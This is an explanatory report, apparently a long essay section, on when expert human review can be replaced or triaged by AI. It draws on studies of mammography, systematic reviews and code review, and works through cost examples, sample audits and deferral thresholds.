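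The radiologists may also have overlooked more cancers because of the tag. They spent a median of 16 seconds on a "normal" examination, against 30 on an unclassified one. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged as normal in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000), and 25 among 107,164 in the other group (0.23 per 1,000). The counts are small and the groups weren't random, so the tag may not explain the difference, but it is what we would expect if doctors sometimes accept wrong AI advice.

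### Systems that report images without a radiologist

Within narrow limits, a few approved systems issue results that no specialist has read. In 2022 the company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which can report a chest X-ray by itself if it finds nothing abnormal. A radiologist reports all other X-rays.

Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink on 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals and published the results in 2023. It flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays but cleared only 28% of the normal ones, or about 8% of all the X-rays in the test. Of the 130 X-rays it cleared, ten were abnormal, or one in thirteen. That error rate is high partly because nearly three quarters of these patients had something abnormal, and it would be lower among healthier people. The study judged ChestLink against the opinion of specialist radiologists, so it didn't use later outcomes either.

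In 2018 the US FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease in adults with diabetes who haven't already been diagnosed with it. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the software recommends either referring the patient or testing again in a year. In its main trial, it correctly identified about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it. Many of these patients would otherwise have had no eye test, so the detection rate may be acceptable here, though it would be worrying if the software were replacing specialists.

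The system is now sold as LumineticsCore. The published figures for both products are several years old and may not apply to the versions in use in late 2026.

### Repeating a year's work in two days

Systematic reviews of medical studies have something close to an answer key, although no registry records the true answers. A systematic review tries to find every study on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and combine the results. The team first searches databases, which may return thousands of articles. In screening, two people usually decide independently which articles qualify. In data extraction, the team copies out the numbers, such as how many patients had a stroke in each group. The team also judges each study's risk of bias. In synthesis, it combines the numbers into an overall estimate. The process often takes more than a year.

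*Automation of systematic reviews with large language models* (Cao, 2025) introduced otto-SR, a set of language-model agents for systematic reviews. Cao and his colleagues said that it had reproduced and updated 12 reviews in two days, a job they estimated at about 12 work-years. The reviews made up one issue of the journal of Cochrane, an international organisation known for rigorous systematic reviews.

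How many qualifying articles otto-SR finds matters more than its speed, which got most of the attention. In a comparison with graduate-level human researchers on 32,357 articles from five earlier reviews, otto-SR found 96.7% of the articles that qualified, and the people found 81.7%. At those rates, in a review with 60 relevant studies, otto-SR would miss two and the people would miss eleven. Both correctly rejected about 98% of the articles that didn't qualify. On 4,495 items of data, otto-SR was right 93.1% of the time and people were right 79.7% of the time.

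The researchers used different methods to decide who was right at different steps. For screening, they used the original authors' final decisions. This is convenient, but the original authors can be wrong, and a person who disagrees with them about a borderline study is counted as having made an error. For data extraction, adjudicators decided the correct answer without knowing where each answer came from, which is a better method because it prevents them from favouring either side.

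For the 12 Cochrane reviews, two people examined every discrepancy between otto-SR and the original. The revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the extra 50 may have been published after the original searches, since otto-SR also updated the reviews. After people verified the data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one review lost its significant result. If the additions are right, people had been relying on incomplete conclusions.

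However, checking only the discrepancies can't find studies that otto-SR and the original authors both missed. The method also included human verification, so the 12 reviews don't show what would have happened if readers had relied directly on the agents' output. The revised abstract makes a weaker claim on this point than the first. It omits the reference to two days and describes automating three laborious tasks instead of an "end-to-end" workflow.

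### Objections, and Cochrane's own test

A University of Cambridge guide cites a 2025 study by Clark and colleagues in which generative AI tools missed 68% to 96% of the relevant studies that people had found. This is compatible with otto-SR's much better result, because those tools were searching for studies themselves, while otto-SR's catch rate measures how well it sorts articles that a search has already returned. Handing the search to an agent because it is good at screening would be a serious mistake.

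*Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*, an opinion article in *Nature* by people involved in Cochrane's tool evaluations, argues that experts have to verify what language models produce because the models invent information. It adds that private companies own most of the tools, which is a problem for drug and medical device reviews, which must be independent of industry. Private ownership makes a tool's catch rate harder for outsiders to check, though it doesn't make the rate wrong. The models behind a tool also change quickly. According to UBC Wiki, otto-SR used GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction, and OpenAI has since replaced both several times.

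In November 2025, Cochrane issued a joint position on AI with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) allows review authors to use AI but makes them ultimately responsible for the review, including the decision to use AI. They are therefore responsible for any study the tool misses.

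Cochrane is also running its own comparison. It chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions and put five more in reserve, according to Knowledgespeak's *Cochrane selects Laser AI and Nested Knowledge for evidence synthesis platform study*. Otto-SR was not one of the two. Slides hosted by the National Academies show that Otto-SR scored 7 out of 10 for alignment with the guidelines Cochrane uses for responsible AI, while Laser AI scored 6, so other criteria must have counted too.

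About 15 teams updating Cochrane reviews will compare the tools with two human reviewers. Cochrane has set criteria in advance for the share of relevant studies found, the error rate and ease of use. It can drop a tool that falls short and add another, which makes the design better suited than a single large trial to software that changes every few months. Cochrane expected results in the latter part of 2026.

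### What an ordinary company would need

MASAI is more convincing than the other tests because it assigned women to groups at random, chose in advance an outcome that the radiologists couldn't easily influence, and stated a limit on how much worse AI could be. But the comparison depends on the number of misses, and the 106,000 women in the two groups had only about 175 interval cancers in total.

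The insurer from the earlier example would face the same problem. Its reviewer misses 10 errors in every 1,000 claim files. Suppose the insurer wants to hand the review to AI if AI would miss at most 20% more errors. If AI is exactly as good as the reviewer, the insurer needs about 470 missed errors in each group, or about 47,000 files per group, to have an 80% chance of showing that AI is within this margin. If the insurer would accept 50% more missed errors, it needs about 9,500 files per group. It should choose the margin before seeing any results, so that they don't influence the choice.

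The check also needs an outcome that reveals errors in both directions. Customers complain when an insurer wrongly refuses a claim, but they rarely report being overpaid. If the insurer counted only complaints, an AI that approved nearly every claim would look like an excellent reviewer.

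## Deciding which cases a person still reads

Once an organisation has estimated how many errors its experts and its AI each catch, it has to decide who reads what. An expert can read every file, AI can decide alone, or an expert can read only the files that AI flags. The expert and AI can also both read every file, with either able to stop it. Fairly ordinary shifts in costs and catch rates can change which option is best.

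### Four arrangements for 10,000 files

In an invented example, 400 of 10,000 files (4%) contain a serious error. AI review costs $1 a file, catches 85% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the good files. Expert review costs $60 a file, catches 80% of the errors and never flags a good file. Each missed error costs $5,000, and each good file wrongly stopped costs $200. An expert who reads only the flagged files clears every false flag but upholds only 95% of the correct flags. The example assumes that the expert and the AI miss errors independently. If they tended to miss the same errors, having both read every file would catch fewer of them.

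| Arrangement | Cost of reading | Errors missed | Good files stopped | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reads everything | $600,000 | 80 | 0 | $1,000,000 |
| AI decides alone | $10,000 | 60 | 480 | $406,000 |
| Expert reads only what AI flags | $59,200 | 77 | 0 | $444,200 |
| Both read everything, either can stop a file | $610,000 | 12 | 480 | $766,000 |

AI alone is cheapest, even though double reading prevents 48 more errors. Preventing those errors saves $240,000, but the expert's time costs $600,000. Double reading would be cheaper than AI alone if a missed error cost more than $12,500 ($600,000 divided by 48), or if the AI missed more than 150 errors instead of 60, which means a catch rate below 62.5%. AAAI's review system caught 63.9% of planted errors, just above that rate.

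The totals leave out some reasons for choosing each arrangement. An expert who reads everything learns from the files, can answer for each decision, and may notice a problem that nobody told the AI to look for. AI alone is fast and doesn't tire, but it wrongly stops 480 files and no one looks at them again. If an expert reads the flagged files, a person decides every refusal, as Medicare requires for denials in WISeR. Double reading has by far the highest catch rate, at 97%, so it suits work where one missed error can be disastrous.

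### When the expert overrules a correct flag

Having an expert check the AI's flags lowers the catch rate in this example from 85% to just under 81%. The expert never sees the 60 errors that the AI missed, so they can only remove flags, and they mistakenly remove 17 correct ones. Those 17 mistakes cost $85,000 and the expert's time costs $49,200, which together exceed the $96,000 saved by clearing the false flags.

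An expert who checks the AI's flags would have to uphold more than 97% of the correct ones for this to work better than AI alone. Otherwise, checking flags is better only if a wrongly stopped file costs more than about $280, or a missed error costs less than about $2,750. Checking flags is therefore most worthwhile when wrongful stops are expensive and missed errors are fairly cheap. Many organisations that promise a person will check whatever the AI finds probably have the opposite case in mind.

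The problem doesn't show up in records of reversals. The expert in the example overturns 497 of 820 flags, or 61%, close to the 58% of initial refusals that physicians overturned in Texas. A manager might take such a figure as proof that the expert is needed, without knowing that 17 of the reversals were mistakes. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in companies, treats human review as part of the system under test instead of assuming that people correctly decide every case they review.

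People do overrule AI when they shouldn't. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid members of the public to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and for some statements they also saw GPT-4o's estimate of how likely the statement was to be true. The economists had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely to be true were true. About 2,000 people took part in the main comparison.

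| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, people without AI for the rest | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, people who see its estimate for the rest | 74.9% |

When the AI was confident, people who saw its estimate did worse than if they had followed it. When the AI was completely unsure, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The best policy therefore gave people only the uncertain cases. Showing them the AI's estimate on those cases made almost no difference.

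According to the economists' analysis, the participants gave the AI's estimates about the right weight but had too much faith in their own information. Of the statements they called certainly true, 16% were false. If professionals overrule AI for the same reason, telling them how accurate it is may not help much. The participants were lay people, though, and an expert may have better grounds for disagreeing. An organisation can check whether its experts are right to disagree by including some flags with known answers in their normal work.

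### Which files are worth reading

The cases that AI is unsure about differ from the cases it flags. Suppose the AI in the example gives each file an accurate probability of containing a serious error. Having a person read a file that the AI would pass costs $60 and gives an 80% chance of catching any error. The reading is worth the money if the probability of an error is above 1.5%, since 1.5% × 80% × $5,000 = $60.

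If the AI would stop a file, having an expert read it can save at most $200, the cost of a wrongful stop. A perfect expert should read the file if the flag has more than a 30% chance of being wrong. For an expert who overturns one correct flag in twenty, that threshold rises to about 69%, because each of those mistakes costs $5,000. A 69% chance that the flag is wrong means a 31% chance that the file contains an error. The expert should therefore read files with an error probability between 1.5% and about 31%, and the AI should pass files below that range and stop those above it.

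*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) gives a general form of this rule. A case should go to a person when the expected cost of the AI's error is greater than the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's errors. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) uses a simpler version, which assumes the reviewer is always right. An agent should act without asking only if its chance of being wrong is less than the review cost divided by the error cost. With the figures here, its chance of being correct must exceed 98.8%. The paper also proves that expected costs rise the further an agent misjudges its own accuracy.

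An organisation without enough expert hours to read every file in that range should start with the files where a reading saves the most, so each extra hour will save less than the one before. The ranking should reflect both the chance of an error and its cost, since a 3% chance of losing $50,000 deserves attention before a 10% chance of losing $1,000. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that the ranking should also reflect whether a reviewer could fix the problem and how long that would take. In its benchmark, with enough capacity to review 20% of the outputs, this fuller ranking did hardly better than risk alone on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. It did better on another, which depended on assumptions about the kinds of error a reviewer could act on. An organisation whose errors all cost roughly the same can probably rank files by the chance of an error alone.

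### Auditing the files nobody reads

All these calculations depend on how many errors the AI misses, which triage makes hard to measure. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies how a language model can share work with overloaded experts, calls this problem selective feedback, because only the cases sent to a person reveal whether the AI was right. If a person sees only flagged files, the organisation will learn how often the AI flags files wrongly but not how often it misses errors.

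In a sample audit, an expert fully checks randomly chosen unflagged files, and the organisation uses the results to estimate the errors in the rest. If 1% of the unflagged files were faulty, the chance of drawing 300 good ones in a row would be 0.99^300, or just under 5%. So if the expert checks about 300 files and finds no errors, the organisation can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If the expert notices only 80% of errors, the same result requires about 370 files.

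In the example, 60 of the 9,180 unflagged files are faulty, or 0.65%. An audit of 300 would typically find two errors and would find none only 14% of the time. Two errors in 300 suggests about 61 missed errors in all, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 219, so the AI's catch rate could be anywhere from 61% to 98%. Double reading becomes cheaper than AI alone at 150 missed errors, which is within that interval, so this audit is too small to determine which arrangement to use. If an audit of 1,000 files found seven errors, the interval would run from about 26 to 132, which is below 150 and so favours AI alone. That audit would cost $60,000 at $60 a file, but even with that expense included, AI alone would be much cheaper than double reading.

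Small audits are even worse at detecting changes. Suppose the organisation audits 300 unflagged files after each update of its AI and raises the alarm if it finds five or more errors. With 60 missed errors in the whole pile, it would raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. If an update doubled the number to 120, the audit would detect the increase only about 35% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the organisation would need to check about 1,400 files.

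Surgery has long had the same problem. Medical Xpress (2016) describes a study of patient death rates for individual surgeons in England, where the average surgeon performed 55 bowel operations in three years and about 3% of patients died within 90 days. That many operations gave only a 20% chance of detecting a surgeon with a much higher death rate, so most surgeons with poor results would have looked normal. Most AI reviewers that had got worse would also look normal if people checked so few of their cases.

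An organisation can get more from the same hours of review by sampling more heavily from the files the AI nearly flagged, then adjusting for this when it estimates the total number of errors. It still needs to sample some files from every group, or it would never find the errors the AI made with confidence.

### Setting the threshold from experts' grades

The range from 1.5% to 31% is useful only if the AI's probabilities are accurate, and a model's estimates of its own reliability often aren't. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reports that earlier research found language models' assessments of their own answers to be informative but imperfectly calibrated. Even a small miscalibration matters, because if files that the AI rates at 1% actually have a 3% chance of an error, it will pass files that an expert should have read.

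Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, set the threshold from experts' grades instead. In the workflows they study, one model writes an answer, another scores it and gives feedback, and the first can then revise its answer. The organisation has to decide what score an answer needs to go out without a human check, and how many attempts to allow.

The organisation begins by listing possible rules, each with a minimum score and a maximum number of attempts. It then runs the workflow on trial tasks, using a randomly chosen minimum score for each, and experts grade the first answer that reaches this score. For each rule, the organisation calculates the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were the highest it can tolerate. (For a rule with no errors, this is the same calculation as for the 300 clean files.) The rule passes if this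 probability is very low. Any rule could pass by luck, so testing many requires stronger evidence for each than testing one alone. The organisation adopts the passing rule that releases the most answers. If none passes, experts keep all the work.

Cho and Sun tried this on 8,495 questions about company financial reports, with a limit of 5% errors among released answers. After ten attempts, 11% of the answers were still wrong. They first tested rules that used only the checking model's scores, with no expert grades. Releasing an answer after three or five consecutive scores of at least 0.90 or 0.95 automated 77% to 87% of the questions, but 5.7% to 8.2% of the released answers were wrong. When they required three perfect scores in a row, the workflow released only 1.3% of the answers.

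With expert grades, their method found a rule between these extremes, which released an answer as soon as it got one perfect score within ten attempts. This automated 25% of the questions, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. But finding the rule took a lot of grading. With 1,000 graded answers, the method automated no questions in 27 of 30 repetitions, so the average share automated was only 2.5%. With 5,000, it chose this rule in 29 of 30, and the average rose to 24.2%.

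At the $60 a file in the earlier example, grading 5,000 answers would cost $300,000. Releasing a quarter of later files would save an average of $15 per file, so the grading would pay for itself after about 20,000 files. Much of this cost comes from comparing many rules at once, most of which are too lax. If the organisation had chosen the successful rule in advance and tested only that one, about 100 graded answers would usually have been enough for the same 90% confidence. Starting with one strict rule is therefore cheaper than searching for the safe rule that releases the most files.

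The number of grades needed also depends on how far the AI's error rate is below the limit. In Cho and Sun's simulations, 600 grades were enough when the error rate was five percentage points below the limit, but 16,300 were needed when it was one point below. They prove that no other method can avoid this steep increase. On a harder set of questions, 800 grades were not enough to approve any rule at the 5% limit, although the best rule had an error rate of 1.5% in the trial data.

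Extra attempts can also make passing scores less reliable on hard questions. Among answers that scored at least 0.90, 13% of those that passed on the first attempt were wrong, compared with 25% of those that passed later. Repeated attempts seem to give the writing model more chances to get a wrong answer past the checking model. This hardly happened among answers with a perfect score.

The "expert" grades in this study were the benchmark's own answers, which the researchers corrected with some help from AI. They dropped 377 questions whose answers they couldn't reliably determine. Real experts would disagree about some of the answers, and a company can't drop its unclear files. The guarantee covers only the average error rate, and it holds only while the models and the mix of tasks stay the same.

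### Does checking become the scarce input?

Human time makes up much of the expense of review in the invented totals. Catalini and colleagues argue that the same is becoming true across the whole economy. In their model, a task is safe to automate if AI does it more cheaply than a worker would, and if a person can check the result within the firm's checking budget. A growing number of tasks meet only the first condition, and these are the dangerous ones. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to respond by replacing full checks with triage and sampling, as in the examples above.

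How difficult a result was to produce doesn't determine how difficult it is to check. A mathematician can verify a proof without knowing how an AI found it. By contrast, chemists could make thalidomide before anyone could verify its long-term side effects. In the model, the cost of checking rises with the time it takes for a mistake to show and falls with the reviewer's experience. More experienced reviewers don't necessarily make checking cheaper, though, because their pay may rise faster than their productivity.

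How much a firm spends on checking depends on how much of the harm from errors it has to pay for. In the example, suppose a missed error does $15,000 of damage, but the firm bears only $5,000 of it. The firm will choose AI alone, which costs it $406,000, over double reading, which would cost it $766,000. Once the harm to others is included, AI alone is the more expensive option, at $1,006,000 compared with $886,000 for double reading.

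Some estimates of these costs leave out harm to others. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, weighs reviewers' hourly pay against the cost of an undetected error, which it estimates from the customers the business would lose. That figure is reasonable for a company's accounts, but it excludes harm to people who were never customers. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules and mandatory insurance to make firms pay for more of the harm. According to MIT Sloan, Catalini doubts that limiting AI to assisting people would work, because firms are under too much competitive pressure to use it.

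Catalini and colleagues leave the full mathematics of the verification market to a later version of their paper. Two of the studies above give reasons to doubt that human checking will be so scarce, though neither was written in response to the paper.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o in their experiment, the best policy would still send a fair number of statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting AI decide everything. If people add so little accuracy, a shortage of them hardly matters. This projection is for lay people checking facts, not experts. It also depended on human work, since the economists could not have measured the AI's accuracy if annotators had not already established which statements were true.

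Another objection, based on Cho and Sun's results, is that the number of grades needed to approve a rule doesn't depend on how many files the rule will later handle. An audit of 300 files that finds no errors supports the same claim about the error rate whether the pile holds ten thousand files or ten million. The cost of checking per file can therefore fall as AI output grows, even if each expert reading costs the same.

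This works only for the error rate. At 1%, ten million files still contain 100,000 errors, and knowing the rate doesn't locate any of them. The organisation also needs new grades whenever it changes its model. If it does this four times a year and needs 1,000 expert readings each time, it needs 4,000 readings a year. That is 0.4% of the files if it handles a million a year and 40% if it handles 10,000. With fewer than 4,000 files, it would be easier to have an expert read everything. Human checking is therefore most likely to remain scarce in work with few cases and serious consequences, such as drug approval, where there may never be enough files to show that AI can be trusted with them.

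## What happened to review when AI began writing most of the code

Software development shows what happens to expert review when the amount of work to check rises quickly. Because its tools log every review, researchers can follow the same teams from before they used AI until agents write most of their code.

A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code with a description of what it does. The programmer or a software tool picks one or more reviewers, who read the changed lines and comment. The programmer then revises the code, sometimes over several rounds. Once a reviewer approves the pull request, someone merges it, which makes it part of the program. If the change causes trouble later, a developer can revert it, usually with another pull request that undoes it.

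### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached that goal in the tenth month. By then, about 90% of its pull requests carried its label for AI-written code.

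Developers started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's monthly output after starting with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, reaching about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. The raw doubling also includes changes that affected everyone at the company. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use AI. They don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

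The review figures are company-wide trends, not results from this before-and-after comparison. Other changes at the company may have contributed to them.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
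| Pull requests that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. At the rates in the table, human reviewers commented on about 65 of those, up from 39, and about 99 had no human review, up from 11. Most of the additional pull requests therefore received no human comments.

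The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment as before. The most likely explanation is that reviewers are reading less closely. However, reviewers can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, and most changes at Google already passed without comment before AI.

Pull requests that drew review comments got no faster. Before the target, the slowest tenth of them took at least 63 hours from start to merge, and in 2026 they took at least 73. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author. The company kept up by letting more of its code skip human review.

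### What flat reverts can show

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and it didn't rise among developers who adopted AI. It would probably have risen if weaker review had let many more serious bugs through. He and colleagues also looked at what authors did in the week after an AI-written pull request merged. They were more likely than usual to submit a bug fix, but also more likely to submit a new feature, by about the same amount. This suggests that the extra bug fixes came more from authors being busy than from faulty code.

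A steady revert rate is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that review still works, because many bugs never lead to a revert. In an invented example, a company handles 1,000 pull requests a month, of which 100 contain a bug. Review catches 60 of the bugs and misses 40. Developers revert a quarter of those 40 changes and patch or never notice the rest, so 1% of pull requests end in a revert. A year later, the company handles 3,000 pull requests a month and 300 contain a bug, but review catches only 40% of the bugs, so 180 get through. Agents have made patches easier to write, so developers revert only one in six of the faulty changes. That makes 30 reverts, which is still 1% of pull requests, although more than four times as many bugs reach users.

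Nobody knows whether anything like this happened at the company, but some of its figures are consistent with it. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times the earlier level, and look flat only as a share of a total that also grew. Bug-fix pull requests grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether those fixes repaired old bugs or new ones, and AI tools write clearer titles, which makes fixes easier to recognise. They also point out that people may have used AI for safer changes, and that counting reverts and quick fixes doesn't capture problems that build up slowly, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

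Even if quality did hold steady, we wouldn't know why. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or human review may never have caught many bugs, as the Google engineers' answers suggested. A company could find out by auditing a sample of merged pull requests, including some that no person had reviewed.

### Review load at Meta

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports similar pressure at a much larger company. Over a year, the typical change merged by a person roughly doubled in size and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, which together imply about three times as much code per developer. Meta attributes over 80% of the growth to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though the paper gives no figure, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

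Meta responded with RADAR, the triage system that merges some lower-risk changes without a human reviewer. A statistical model first estimates the risk that a change will cause an incident. For most changes that pass, a language model then reads the code. It can approve a change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and it finds nothing on a list of risks, such as logic errors or security holes. By default, code written by people qualifies only if it is among the safest 5% of changes. Changes from some routine AI tasks can qualify if they are in the safest half and the same kind of task has caused no incidents in the past 60 days.

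RADAR has merged over 331,000 changes. Meta reverts them a third as often as other changes, and they cause incidents one-fiftieth as often. But RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe, so these ratios are a poor measure of how well the AI reviews code. In an example from the paper, the risk model flags 10% of changes, which include 60% of those that cause incidents. Even without AI review, the other 90% would cause incidents at about a thirteenth of the rate of the flagged changes.

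A fairer test would randomly send some qualifying changes to human reviewers and compare the incidents that follow. RADAR has handled over 25,000 changes in a day, so Meta has enough changes to try this.

### Open-source projects disagree

Open-source projects are easier to study independently because anyone can read their code and reviews. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue for auditing whether developers understand their own work. As part of that argument, they examined open-source projects from 224 organisations involved in AI, comparing the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters up to June 2026.

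People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI in both periods. The rate for those with signs of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears if each contributor counts equally instead of each pull request, so a few prolific contributors may account for most of it. The clearest decline was among 42 "fleet" accounts, which use automation to submit hundreds of pull requests a quarter. People reviewed about half of their pull requests in early 2024 and fewer than 30% later, or about 40% if only projects active throughout are counted.

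Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI and to 46% for the others. Regular contributors were submitting nearly three times as much code, so the rate would have fallen by about this much if people had written as many comments as before. The two groups are also hard to separate, because only 17% of pull requests had traceable AI use and many of the others probably contained AI-written code too.

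*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found a trend in the opposite direction. In its sample of public projects, the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for code written by people. But for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

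Open-source maintainers may have more freedom to be strict. They can leave a stranger's pull request unmerged for as long as they like, while a company with a target for merged code has a reason to approve pull requests.

### How many bugs review agents catch

Reverts and review rates don't measure how good the AI reviewers are. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with 1,000 old pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each of which had introduced a known bug. Human reviewers had found half of the bugs before the merge and missed the other half, which were reported later. The agents reviewed the original code without being told that it contained a bug, and three language models judged whether any of an agent's top five comments identified it.

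The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs for about $3 per review. Five months earlier, the best Claude model had caught 47.7%. People caught 50%, but only because the researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had found and missed. The agent caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found and 64.2% of those they had missed. If the agent had replaced the human reviewers on 100 such pull requests, it would have missed about 10 bugs that they caught and caught about 32 that they missed. Together, the agent and the reviewers would have caught about 82.

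Agents' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 pull requests from two private codebases at a large company. A drop of that size would bring the best agent's catch rate down to about half. Only 23% of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46% in the public projects, so a reviewer needed to know more about the rest of the system. But this explained only about a fifth of the drop in performance. The models may also have seen some of the public code and its later fixes during training. Companies that want to automate review mostly have private code, so the lower figures are probably a better guide for them.

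The test didn't measure false positives. It also covered only bugs that somebody eventually found, so it left out any kind that people and AI both tend to overlook.

Studies of how projects respond to review agents are harder to interpret. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that GitHub pull requests were merged 45% of the time when only agents had commented on them, compared with 68% when only people had. It concludes that agents can't replace human reviewers. But maintainers may have ignored some pull requests because they didn't want the change, which would leave an agent as the only commenter however good its review was.

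The same study attributes the abandoned pull requests to noisy comments. In 60% of the abandoned requests that only agents had reviewed, fewer than about a third of the comments dealt with a serious problem. However, the researchers didn't calculate this figure for merged pull requests, whose comments may have been just as noisy.

### Who supplies the figures

Some widely quoted figures come from companies that sell AI review, such as Qodo's report that 80% of pull requests receive no human comments when teams use AI review. Chowdhury and colleagues cite this as an industry claim that agents can do most reviews alone. In He and colleagues' data, about 61% of pull requests already had no human comment before the target, and about 79% had none afterwards. Qodo's figure is therefore plausible, but it doesn't show that the pull requests without comments needed none.

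Other suppliers have less direct interests. DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, found that the median pull request had grown by 64%, Houck reported in its newsletter. Several of Yang's co-authors work at Microsoft, which sells the Copilot software that ran the agents in their test, but they also report that the agents did badly on private code. The company that He and colleagues studied supplied its data but took no part in the analysis.

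Incidents would be a better measure than reverts because they reflect harm to users. But the incident figures here come from companies describing systems they built, and none comes from an independent comparison of firms that use a lot of AI with firms that use little.

### From no human review to senior sign-off

StrongDM, a security software company, instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans", Newman and colleagues report. Its agents write and check the code with little or no human involvement, a setup the industry calls a "software factory". At the other extreme, guidelines from Debian, which maintains a free operating system, and OWASP, a software security foundation, require a person to review every pull request.

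Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a system that approves over 19% of the company's pull requests with no human reviewer. Agents drive over 93% of all pull requests in Intercom's two main codebases. Separate agents check whether the description makes sense, whether the code matches it, and whether the code is safe and logically correct. The system won't approve large changes, which gives engineers a reason to keep theirs small. Any engineer can still request a human review. The person who ships a change must watch it go live and be ready to undo it.

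In one test on old pull requests, the system flagged a harmless-looking one-line wording change because the new text contradicted a rule elsewhere in the program. A person who hadn't worked on that rule recently would probably have missed the contradiction.

Intercom's numbers are less convincing than that example. Its pilot had no reverts among just over 100 pull requests, but a true revert rate of almost 3% could also produce that result. It also reports reverting 0.53% of AI-written server code, compared with 5.39% of human-written code. But if agents do nearly all the work, the little code that people still write may be unusually difficult or urgent. Downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. This is more encouraging because downtime affects users, though better monitoring or faster repairs could explain some of the fall.

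Anthropic seems to be moving further in this direction. Bodkin and colleagues cite a post by Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Cherny sorted companies' use of AI into steps and placed Anthropic on the third, where automatic reviews and limits on what agents receive provide the protection and people step in only for exceptions. He said the company was pushing toward the fourth step, where hundreds or thousands of agents run, most of them started by other agents. Anthropic has also quoted an employee who described days when everything breaks and they can't work out why.

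*Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched a test version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests on GitHub, in November 2026. Anthropic therefore sells both agents that write code and agents that help clear the resulting backlog of reviews. The reviews may still be good, but customers have good reason to measure for themselves what share of problems they catch.

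In March 2026, after a series of outages, Amazon began requiring senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by more junior colleagues. The timing alone doesn't show that AI-written code caused the outages, or that senior engineers would have prevented them. The rule gives senior engineers, who are already in short supply, more code to review, so whether it helps depends on how much time Amazon gives them to do it.

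### Should people stop reading every line?

The best argument for ending line-by-line human review rests on comparing AI with the review that people actually do under this load. At the company that He and colleagues studied, most human reviews were silent approvals, and the typical reviewer was giving twice as many of these as before. Intercom argues that when people can't keep up with AI-written code, either changes pile up or reviewers start approving them after a glance, which it considers more dangerous. It adds that people had approved every product change that caused an outage. On public code, the best agent now catches nearly two thirds of the bugs that human reviewers missed.

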